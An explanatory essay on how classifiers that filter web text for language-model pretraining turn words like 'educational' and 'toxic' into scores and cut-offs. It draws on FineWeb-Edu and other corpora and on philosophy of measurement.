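# How data-filtering classifiers define words such as "toxic" and "educational"

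## How web text is filtered before a model is trained

A data-filtering classifier is a small statistical model that scores every document in a large collection, so that developers can choose which ones to keep before they train a language model. The score usually represents how well a document fits a word that describes what developers want to keep or remove. They want pages that are "educational" or of high "quality", and they want to remove pages that are "toxic". They use a classifier to approximate these judgements because nobody can read billions of web pages.

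### The stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns to do this in pretraining. The model's numbers start out random, and training on a huge corpus adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers publish the data along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that they chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. These two stages, along with an extension to longer documents, took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the largest model.

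Next, the developers fine-tune the model by training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions and doesn't merely continue the text. Many developers then train a reward model. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score, and its scores guide further training of the language model. The number of annotators can be very small. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count 28 for one widely used preference dataset from Peking University. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, as the Olmo team does in its preference stage.

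Pretraining data comes mostly from web crawls, which are collections of pages that a program downloads by following links. The standard one is Common Crawl, which a non-profit of the same name has run since 2007. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected over two weeks. These pages are not a random sample of the web. Ziems and colleagues trace the crawl to a crowdsourced list of starting addresses from 2008, and note that crawls of this kind lean towards wikis, news sites and blogs, and heavily towards English. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, points out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

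Developers filter web text because much of a crawl is menus, spam and gibberish, and training on such text mostly wastes computing time. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) dispute that this will always be true. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes on each, repeating the data many times. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. They extrapolate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens may overtake filtered data once a training run reaches about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 10²⁴, a million times fewer. These figures suggest that filtering will remain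 useful for a long time.

### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a retired harbour pilot keeps a web page that explains how tides work, with a long table of high-water times, a navigation menu and a cookie notice.

The pipeline begins with text extraction. Common Crawl offers both the raw HTML and a ready-made text version. To build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the company Hugging Face, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) extracted the text from the HTML themselves, as *The FineWeb Datasets* describes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report describes a test on one crawl in which the ready-made text gave a dataset about 25% larger but a worse model, because much of the extra text was boilerplate such as menus. Extraction should remove the pilot's menu and cookie notice.

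The next step is to identify the page's language. A text classifier called fastText estimates how likely the page is to be in English, and Penedo and colleagues keep the page if the estimate is at least 0.65. This step already uses a score and a cut-off, and it can remove most of the text. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, an English filter left 28.2% of the tokens.

The next rules concern the shape of the text. Penedo and colleagues drop addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, pages with heavy repetition, and any page where at least 67% of the lines have fewer than 30 characters. The last rule may remove tide tables as a side effect, because their rows are short. The team compared statistics from a better and a worse version of an old crawl, picked thresholds where the two diverged, tested 16 candidate rules by training small models, and kept the three that raised benchmark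 scores most. Such rules can also depend on the language. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) observe in *propella-1* that a rule requiring closing punctuation fails for languages that don't use any.

Deduplication removes copies, commonly with a method called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes a short numerical fingerprint from them. Penedo and colleagues use 112 fingerprint values in 14 groups of eight, and treat two documents as duplicates if all eight values match in any group. Two documents with similarity *s* have a 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴ chance of matching, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. Deduplication keeps one randomly chosen copy, so if a sailing club has reposted the pilot's explanation, it may keep the club's version instead of the pilot's.

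Documents that pass the earlier filters go to a learned classifier, a function that people fit to labelled examples so that it can sort new cases. Many classifiers first turn the document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that documents with similar content get similar lists. A simple classifier then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score clears the cut-off, the document enters the training corpus.

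Most web text is removed before the classifier runs. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents, had 38.8 billion after the language and rule filters, and 9.7 billion after deduplication, so their classifier scored under 4% of the original documents. The order of the steps varies. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual sequence as quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers also ran their quality classifier before removing duplicates.

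### Why a small classifier stands in for a large model

Asking a capable language model whether each web page is educational would cost too much. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus of only elementary-school material. They estimated that labelling their source collection with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about 46 million dollars, so they had a language model label a subset and trained cheaper classifiers to imitate it. They ran fastText on everything, then a classifier 50 times as expensive on the roughly 266 million documents that remained.

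*Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) reports how much faster a small student classifier runs than the large model that labelled its training data. The labeller, with 32 billion parameters, handled 1.4 requests per second on each processor, while the student, with half a billion, handled 70. The student classified 23.6 billion documents in about a week on 512 processors, which would have taken the labeller more than a year.

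Shrinking the model gave only a 3.6-fold gain. Shortening the answers gave another tenfold gain, and deleting the written instruction gave a further 1.4-fold gain. Because Essential AI trains and runs the student model without that instruction, the student learns the criterion only from the labelled examples, not from the developers' wording.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher's labels can have a good average score and still have learned something rather different from what the teacher was doing. Essential AI compared both with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On random pages, average agreement with the stronger models over twelve labels was 0.74 for the teacher and 0.71 for the student. For the label that flags debris from text extraction, the teacher scored 0.74 and the student 0.27. For technical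 correctness, the student scored higher, at 0.72 against the teacher's 0.52.

### From a word to a kept set

Idahl and colleagues trace the now dominant filtering method to 2024 and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that Hugging Face selected for "educational" value. A large model scores a sample of the text, a small classifier learns to reproduce the scores, and the developers apply a threshold to the whole corpus. The full process has eight steps.

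| Link | What gets settled | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal criterion | The word that matters, such as "educational" | The developers |
| Labelling instruction | The scale, examples and exclusions that spell the word out | The developers, sometimes with software that rewrites prompts |
| Labeller | The people or the model applying the instruction | The developers pick; a model's maker has already shaped its judgement |
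| Labelled sample | Which documents get labels, and how many | The developers |
| Student classifier | Its type, its size and the test of good imitation | The developers, within a computing budget |
| Score | A number for each document | The student classifier, with no person looking |
| Cut-off | The score at which a document stays or goes | The developers, often by comparing small trained models on benchmarks |
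| Kept set | The text that reaches the model | Nobody separately; it follows from score and cut-off |

In symbols, let *D* be the documents that reach the classifier, *f*(*x*) the score of document *x*, and *t* the cut-off. When the filter looks for wanted text, the kept set is

*K* = {*x* in *D* : *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*}.

When it looks for unwanted text, such as toxic pages, the inequality flips and *K* = {*x* in *D* : *f*(*x*) < *t*}.

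Labelling instructions range from a single sentence to the length of a book chapter. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks revising theirs, which covers 18 properties of a document and runs to some 8,000 words. Li and colleagues started from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and then used optimisation software to refine the prompts, so the software wrote part of their definition of "elementary". Idahl and colleagues also found that the content filters on commercial models sometimes blocked the labelling of problematic documents, which are the ones a safety label is meant to identify, so they labelled a small subset by hand instead.

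A plain cut-off includes each page once or not at all, but a quality score can also be used to set how often a page appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues divide the pages on each topic into twenty tiers by quality score and vary how often each tier appears. In one of their examples, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of kept documents that are wanted, and recall is the share of wanted documents that are kept. If 100 of 1,000 pages are educational and a filter keeps 80 pages, 60 of them educational, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 67%. If a higher cut-off leaves only 30 pages, 28 of them educational, precision rises to 93%, but recall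 falls to 28% and F1 to 43%.

The cut-off score affects how much text a classifier counts as "mathematics". Essential AI trained a simple fastText classifier to find mathematics and checked it against pages from 42 sites that people had vetted. With a cut-off of 0.5, it found 74.6% of those pages and kept 3.8% of the crawl. With a cut-off of 0.1, the same classifier found 98.5% of the pages but kept nearly half the crawl, about twelve times as much text.

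Li and colleagues instead gave up recall for precision. On two test sets with grade labels, their filter kept only 35 to 42% of the elementary-school passages and almost none of the harder ones. The elementary passages it removed were longer and had more complex vocabulary than those it kept, so the filtered corpus represents the simpler end of elementary-school text.

All three measures depend on which labels are treated as correct, and that choice can matter more than the filter. Li and colleagues' filter let through 2.48% of the 6,000 passages labelled as above elementary level in one test set, or about 149. When the researchers read those passages, they found concepts beyond elementary school in three. Most filters of this kind are tested against the labeller's output on documents held back from training. A high F1 then means that the student copies the labeller well. It doesn't show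 whether the labeller applied "educational" as the developers or anyone else would.

### Word lists, reference sets and written instructions

Not every filter has all eight links. The oldest kind is a word list. The developers of C4, a corpus from 2019, discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". The score is the number of listed words on the page, and the cut-off is one. There is no labeller and no student, and anyone can read the list and see why a page was removed. But the filter ignores context, so it removes a medical page as well as an obscene one if both contain a listed word.

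A second approach replaces the instruction with a reference set, a collection of documents that the developers regard as good. To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Membership in the collection serves as the label, so nobody has to define "quality". In a variant of this approach, developers train a small language model on Wikipedia and drop pages that it predicts poorly. Idahl and colleagues object that fluent nonsense passes this test, while computer code and conversation do badly.

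The third option is to train a classifier on labels assigned by following a written instruction. Only this option has the full chain from instruction to labeller to classifier. A language model assigned the labels for FineWeb-Edu, and human raters did so for Perspective API, Google's scorer for "toxic" comments. A written instruction makes the criterion explicit, unlike a reference set, but the labeller has to interpret it, and the classifier then learns only from the labeller's answers. Developers also combine methods. Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, removes toxic text with both rules and classifiers, so a page can be removed because it contains a listed word or because of its classifier score, even if it contains no listed word.

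## What makes a classifier a definition

Whether developers start from a word list, a reference set or a written instruction, they end up with a procedure that sorts pages. That procedure could be treated as the definition, so that "educational" in a given corpus means whatever scores above the cut-off. Philosophers of science have long called this an operational definition, one that fixes a term's meaning by the procedure for applying it. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers argued for decades over the limits of such definitions.

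### Bridgman's rule

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman studied materials under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his apparatus reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. The known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to find new ways to measure them. Einstein's work also impressed him because it showed that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to compare them.

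Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, turned these lessons into a general rule: a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", the steps people take to apply it. His main example is length. To find the length of a house, one lays a measuring rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to the mark and counts the repeats. This is impractical for a large area of land, so surveyors measure one base line with a tape and calculate the rest from the angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. Astronomers use rougher inferences for distances to remote stars, such as a link between a star's brightness and its spectrum. Physicists calculate the spacing of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman concluded that these are, strictly speaking, different concepts and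 should have different names.

He also advised that, to discover what people mean by a term, we should watch what they do with it and disregard what they say about it. By this standard, developers show what they mean by "educational" when they compute *f*(*x*) for every page and keep the pages where *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The filter's documentation matters little, even if it describes the word at length.

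### Objections to the rule

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that the rule would multiply concepts endlessly. Every new thermometer design would create a new concept of temperature, and scientists would lose the simple, unified account of nature they seek. Bridgman accepted that two procedures make two concepts. He allowed one name for both as a convenience, provided that the procedures give the same results wherever people can use both, but he warned that finer measurements might one day show a difference.

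Filters give a small example of such a separation. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) compared three classifiers for "educational" value that share an embedding model but learned from the labels of different language models. On 100,000 web documents, their average scores were 1.17, 1.18 and 1.19. After a language model rewrote the documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, one average rose by 0.30 and the others by 0.41 and 0.43. The original match was already weak evidence of a shared concept, because classifiers with equal averages can disagree about individual pages. The unequal increases show that the three were not interchangeable on the rewritten pages. For web filters, the practical counterpart of Hempel's worry about the unity of science is that two corpora can both carry the label "educational"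 and contain different kinds of text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a different objection to Donald Gillies, that the rule makes error impossible. If a concept means nothing more than its method of measurement, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in checking it. A classifier that defined "educational" in this sense could never misjudge a page. Even a bug in the scoring code would only change the word's meaning. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula, taken out of context, went too far.

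Neither objection rules out weaker versions of the idea. In the philosopher Uljana Feest's reading, the psychologists who adopted Bridgman's rule were stating, partially and provisionally, which observations they would count as signs of what they were studying. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, expressed hunger as the time since the last feeding but didn't deny that hunger was also a feeling. Mario Bunge wanted to replace the word "definition" with "indicator hypothesis", because a supposed link between something observable and something hidden can turn out to be false. A developer who writes that "educational" means a score of at least 3 may intend the score only as a provisional, fallible sign that a text is educational.

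### From concept to construct to instrument

Social scientists describe the problem more usefully by splitting the path from word to number into steps. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out such a framework for political science, where researchers have to score countries on contested ideas such as democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to generative AI. The framework starts with a broad concept, which includes all the meanings that people attach to a word. Researchers systematise the concept by choosing one explicit version, the construct. They operationalise the construct by building an instrument to measure it, and the instrument then produces measurements. Classifiers and annotation guidelines both count as instruments.

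Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To systematise it, researchers might pick specific groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list linguistic patterns to look for, like comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The construct is the total number of these patterns in a text. The researchers settle this before they decide who should count the patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers) and write guidelines for them.

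Separating the construct from the instrument makes it clearer what a disagreement is about. Someone who complains that the list leaves out slurs is criticising the construct, while someone who finds that a bug has left one pattern out of the total is criticising the instrument. People from the affected groups can debate the construct without knowing any programming, which is largely why Wallach and colleagues want researchers to hold that debate openly. They say machine learning researchers often jump straight from the broad concept to the instrument, so nobody can say exactly what the instrument measures.

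Some filters have no explicit construct between the word and the classifier. For GPT-3, OpenAI went from "quality" to a classifier by using a reference set. A written scoring scheme, like the one for FineWeb-Edu, is at least an attempt at a construct. But when the definition and the labelling scheme are separate, they can conflict. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's published definition of a toxic comment requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, while its labelling scheme accepted either.

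### Definition, proxy and measurement

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms from automated systems arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, and that people can't see the mismatch when they treat the two as the same thing. For filters, it helps to distinguish three claims someone might make about a score.

The most modest claim is a stipulated definition, such as "In this corpus, an educational page is one that scores at least 3." This can't be false, although it may use the word confusingly.

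A proxy is an observable quantity used in place of something else, and it can be a bad substitute even when people measure it perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American software that selects patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict care costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because Black patients had cost the system less than white patients with comparable needs.

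A measurement comes with a claim about error. If *h* is a person's true height, a ruler reading is *h* + *e*, where *e* is the error. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by larger amounts, so averaging over a million profiles would not remove the bias. Similarly, if a labeller overrates one style of writing, collecting more of its labels gives the student classifier more chances to learn that bias.

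Writers on filtering switch between these claims. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call the student classifier a proxy because it reproduces a much larger model's judgements. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) refers to quality "defined by" such classifiers, then challenges that notion because training on higher-scoring data doesn't speed up learning as better data should. This challenge makes sense only if "better" has some meaning apart from the classifier's score.

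### Checking an instrument without an answer key

A score that is supposed to measure something has to be checkable. There is no list of correct answers for "educational", and psychologists faced the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed construct validation for any test of a quality that is not "operationally defined" and has no single adequate outside criterion.

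Cronbach and Meehl's method is to collect many predictions that should hold if an interpretation of a test is right. In their invented example, a test is meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead. No single result shows that the interpretation is right. The construct, here proneness to anxiety, gets its meaning from its place in a network of such regularities, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

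They describe several kinds of check. One is to compare groups that should differ. For example, a scale of attitudes to the church ought to separate churchgoers from people who don't attend, though not perfectly. Researchers can also correlate the test with others that claim to measure the same thing, examine whether its items correlate with each other, or watch people take it. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores reflect something other than mathematical ability. Another check is whether coaching raises people's test scores without improving their work at school, in which case the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

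The Wikipedia experiment in effect tests whether changing a web page's presentation can raise its score. The rewriting was supposed to change nothing else, yet with a cut-off of 3, the three classifiers admitted between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents whose originals had scored 2 or less. Part of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make an explanation clearer. But if the scores measured only what a page teaches, rewriting with an instruction to preserve the information should have left them roughly unchanged.

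Jacobs and Wallach combine later versions of these checks into one test of reliability and seven aspects of validity. For an "educational" filter, these correspond roughly to the following questions.

| Check | Question for an "educational" filter |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the same page get the same score next month? |
| Face validity | Do the high-scoring pages look educational? |
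| Content validity | Does the scoring scheme cover everything that makes a page educational, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with a trusted measure, such as careful ratings by teachers? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay put when only the style changes? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict something outside the scheme, such as whether pupils learn from the page? |
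| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what people already believe, for instance that lessons outscore advertisements? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to readers and writers when developers act on the scores? |

The labeller needs the same scrutiny as the student. Many labellers are language models that judge text, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to such models. A high F1 score against the labeller's output can't replace these checks. Hartmann and colleagues raise the same problem for toxicity classifiers tested on labels from the same scheme as their training data.

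An instrument can also become more reliable than the judgements people first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It later proved more consistent than touch and fitted neatly with melting points and gas pressures, so today, when a person and a thermometer disagree, the person is usually wrong. A classifier might likewise become more reliable than its labeller. Essential AI's student model agreed with stronger models about technical correctness more often than its own teacher model did. But people trust thermometers because their readings fit many physical regularities, and nobody has anything comparable for "educational", so for now a disagreement between a classifier and a careful teacher is a reason to check the page.

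### The argument that the filter is the definition

The strong claim, that "educational" in practice means whatever passes the cut-off, rests on three premises:

1. In pretraining, the model learns only from the kept set.
2. For a given pool of documents *D*, the score *f* and the cut-off *t* fix the kept set.
3. The verbal criterion can affect *f* and *t*, through the instruction, the labels and the developers' choices, but it has no other route into the kept set.

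The words therefore affect the pretrained model only through the classifier and the cut-off. Whatever words they begin with, two teams will train on the same pages if they arrive at the same *D*, *f* and *t*, and probably won't if their classifiers differ.

The premises hold up well but need some small repairs. When developers use the score to decide how often a page appears, as the Olmo team did, "the kept set" has to include the number of repeats. Premise 1 covers only pretraining, since developers may use the same word at a later stage with a different instrument. Premise 3 holds even when developers read a sample of the kept set, dislike it and start again. Their own understanding of the word then affects the result by giving them a new *f* or *t*, and the premise is still true of the final run.

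The argument establishes a fact about causes, and it needs a further step to reach a conclusion about meaning. If a household learns of smoke only from an alarm, smoke affects what the family does only through the alarm. But "smoke" still doesn't mean "whatever sets off the alarm". If it did, the family couldn't call it a false alarm when burnt toast set it off.

People complain about filters in this way. Suppose the harbour pilot's page on tides scores 2.4 against a cut-off of 3, and a geography teacher calls the decision a mistake. She seems to be using "educational" correctly, but the strong reading implies that she is misusing it, because a page below the cut-off isn't educational by definition. Filter developers also talk as if labels and filters can be wrong. Li and colleagues reread the passages that their filter had supposedly let through in error and cleared nearly all of them, overruling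 the labels by a standard outside both the labels and the filter. Bridgman's advice to watch what people do with a term supports the teacher too, because developers read samples, rewrite instructions and discard classifiers that get "educational" wrong.

A defender of the strong reading can correctly reply that none of this helps the model during training, when no teacher is there to object and the tide page is as absent as any spam. That is a good reason to call a filter an operational definition in Feest's provisional sense. But it poorly describes what the developers meant by "educational", or what a reader will understand when they announce that they trained on educational text. The announcement is true by stipulation if it means only that every page scored at least 3, but any stronger claim needs the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

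### A hypothetical filter on 10,000 pages

An invented example shows how far the readings can diverge. A labeller marks 1,000 of 10,000 pages as educational. A student classifier trained to imitate the labeller has precision and recall of 0.8, so it also keeps 1,000 pages, but 200 of them are pages the labeller didn't mark.

Suppose people read the 800 matching pages and accept 600 of them (75%) as educational. (Some gap is realistic, since human raters in a small test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the labelling model did.) Nobody has read the other 200 kept pages, and anywhere from none to all of them might be educational in the human sense. So between 600 and 800 of the 1,000 kept pages are educational in that sense, which makes the filter's precision 60% to 80% by the human standard, compared with 100% by stipulation.

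Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the pages that the student rejected. The student rejected 200 pages that the labeller had marked as educational, and both rejected another 8,800. If people would call 75% of the 200 and 5% of the 8,800 educational, the student has missed 150 + 440 = 590 educational pages. Its recall is then only 50 to 58% against people's judgments, compared with 80% against the labeller's.

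A useless filter can still have high accuracy. A classifier that rejected all 10,000 pages would agree with the labeller on 9,000 of them and would have an accuracy of 90% but an F1 of 0. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic model, reports two quality classifiers with high accuracy on noisy web text but an F1 of 0, because neither correctly identified a single high-quality example.

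Developers also routinely keep the wording and change the labeller. Hugging Face used a Llama 3 model to score educational value from 0 to 5, and the Arabic project used Qwen2.5-72B on 100,000 pages. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, used Mistral-Small-24B, and the resulting classifier put 53% of the corpus in the lowest band. These projects worked on different languages, so their results can't show how much of the difference is due to the labeller.

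In the invented example, suppose that a second labeller follows the same instruction and also marks 1,000 pages, including 700 that the first labeller marked. A second student imitates this labeller, again with precision and recall of 0.8. The two filters then share the same instruction and F1 and keep the same number of pages, but their kept sets could have as few as 300 pages in common. If the students' errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is about 460 pages, less than half of each set.

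The final example uses the first labeller and student again and changes only the cut-off. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that people accept 75% of the matching pages at every cut-off. In reality, they would probably accept more of the top-scoring ones.

| Cut-off | Pages kept | Match the labeller | Meet the human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 380 | 285 to 305 |
| Original | 1,000 | 800 | 600 to 800 |
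| Low | 2,000 | 960 | 720 to 1,760 |

The uncertainty in the last column grows with the number of kept pages that the labeller had rejected, which rises from 20 at the high cut-off to 1,040 at the low one. Lowering the cut-off only adds pages, so the loose corpus contains everything in the strict one. Changing the labeller, however, can replace some pages with others, and comparing the two corpora's sizes would not reveal this.

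## "Educational": a scoring prompt turned into a classifier

The last example used invented filters, but several teams have published enough detail about real filters for "educational" text to show what happens when developers change the instruction, the labeller or the cut-off.

### A filter for beginners in programming

The method first drew wide attention as a way to select computer code. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python. The researchers thought most code files online would teach a beginner very little, because many make no sense without other files and others only set constants or configure menus. So they wanted training data that resembled a good textbook.

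The team took about 100,000 files from a pool of more than 35 million and asked GPT-4 to judge each file's "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's judgements from each file's embedding. The selected files contained about 6 billion of the pool's 35 billion tokens.

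Filtering helped a lot on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions from descriptions. A model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.19% when trained on the unfiltered files, but reached 17.68% in fewer than half as many training steps when trained on the filtered ones.

The paper prints one file that the filter scored highly and one that it scored low. The low-scoring file sets the initial values of a text-editor plugin's variables. The high-scoring file has short, well-named functions that measure the distance between vectors, but its Euclidean distance function, as printed, has a bug. It needs the squared lengths of the vectors in both *x* and *y*, but computes them from *x* both times. The quoted instruction doesn't mention correctness, and a classifier that works from an embedding would probably miss one wrong letter anyway.

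### The FineWeb-Edu prompt

Microsoft and Meta later used similar filters on web pages for their Phi-3 and Llama 3 models, but neither released its classifier or the filtered text. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu as an open version. For this dataset, Hugging Face prompted the labeller to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and to score the page by adding up points.

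| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains advertising |
| Second | Some material pertinent to education, though the page may be superficial, disorganised or a poor match for educational standards |
| Third | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, though it may be incomplete or too hard for grade school |
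| Fourth | Something like a textbook chapter, clear and focused, with substantial content such as exercises, at no higher than grade-school level |
| Fifth | Outstanding material for primary or grade school, thorough and easy to follow, with nothing non-educational or complex in it |

The labeller then writes a justification of up to 100 words and gives the total.

The points don't really accumulate, although the scale is called additive. The second point describes a page with faults, so an excellent page doesn't literally earn it, but needs it to score 5. A sensible labeller probably treats the points as levels and picks the one that fits best.

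The prompt's school range is also odd, because "grade school" and "primary school" mean roughly the same thing in American usage, so it covers little more than one level. Penedo and colleagues describe the target as grade-school and middle-school knowledge, but the prompt never mentions middle school. The school level affects the score mainly from the fourth point up. If the harbour pilot's page went on to explain how to predict tides with trigonometry, a labeller following the prompt could give it three points but not a fourth, however good the explanation was.

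Penedo and colleagues specified a grade-school level partly to stop the labeller, a language model, from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. Hugging Face notes that a cut-off of 3 still lets in some advanced pages.

### From 460,000 labels to 1.3 trillion tokens

The labeller, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 460,000 random pages from a single crawl. Penedo and colleagues trained the student classifier on 410,000 of the scores and held back the other 50,000 to test it.

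The student has two parts. An existing model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns a page *x* into an embedding *e*(*x*). A linear regression then computes the score:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*

Training adjusted only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and left the embedding model frozen. The student can therefore learn a feature of educational writing only if the embedding already represents it in a form that a weighted sum can use.

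The team rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3, so a page needed a raw score of only about 2.5. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The filter removed 92% of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues then trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. Filtering changed only the choice of pages, but it produced large gains. Scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 mostly academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

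### How benchmarks settled the cut-off

Hugging Face tried several prompt formats and found that the additive scale "worked best". As the labeller, it tried two of Mistral's Mixtral models, Llama 3, and a jury of all three. It kept Llama 3 alone because that gave the "most reliable" results, but it doesn't explain how it measured reliability.

The choice of cut-off is better documented. Hugging Face trained small models on the text that passed each possible cut-off and compared them on benchmarks. Cut-offs above 3 gave better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but much worse results on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. A cut-off of 3 gave the best average result.

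The prompt's wording suggests a cut-off higher than 3. It describes a three-point page as usable but with "notable limitations", and a page needs four points to count as "highly relevant and beneficial" for education. A teacher who wanted educational pages would presumably start at 4. Hugging Face chose 3 because stricter filtering made models worse at predicting everyday scenes, a reason unrelated to whether a page would help in a classroom.

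This was a reasonable way to build a training corpus, because the aim was a capable model. Hugging Face says that "high quality" is poorly defined and that people can't always recognise it by reading a document. But this method makes the boundary of "educational" depend on which benchmarks the developers average and on the size of the models they test.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how much this matters. It compares models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the web corpus under test. The corpora included FineWeb-Edu and the looser, 5.4-trillion-token version that Hugging Face released with a cut-off of 2.

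| Benchmark | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| PIQA | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| ARC, harder questions | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Average of all ten | 53.2 | 53.2 |

The averages are equal, so a team going by these results could have chosen either cut-off. But the comparison reflects repetition as well as content. Su and colleagues estimate that the stricter corpus has only 0.2 trillion tokens left after thorough deduplication, so its model was trained on much of the text three or four times. The looser corpus has 1.1 trillion and needed little repetition.

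### What an F1 of 82% measures

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for the student at the cut-off of 3, and take this as a sign that it performs strongly at recognising educational content. But they treated Llama 3's labels on the 50,000 held-back pages as correct, so the figure shows only that the student's labels match Llama 3's fairly well.

In a test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, human annotators using the FineWeb-Edu prompt scored pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the labelling model did. Much of the problem with the classifier therefore starts with the labelling model. But the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

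In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026) had 12 language models score 100 documents on the FineWeb-Edu scale, with prompts in both English and Romanian, and compared the results with reference scores. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight, ranged from 0.96 to 1.61 points on the five-point scale. Llama-3-70B, the original FineWeb-Edu labeller, had an error of 1.42 with the English prompt.

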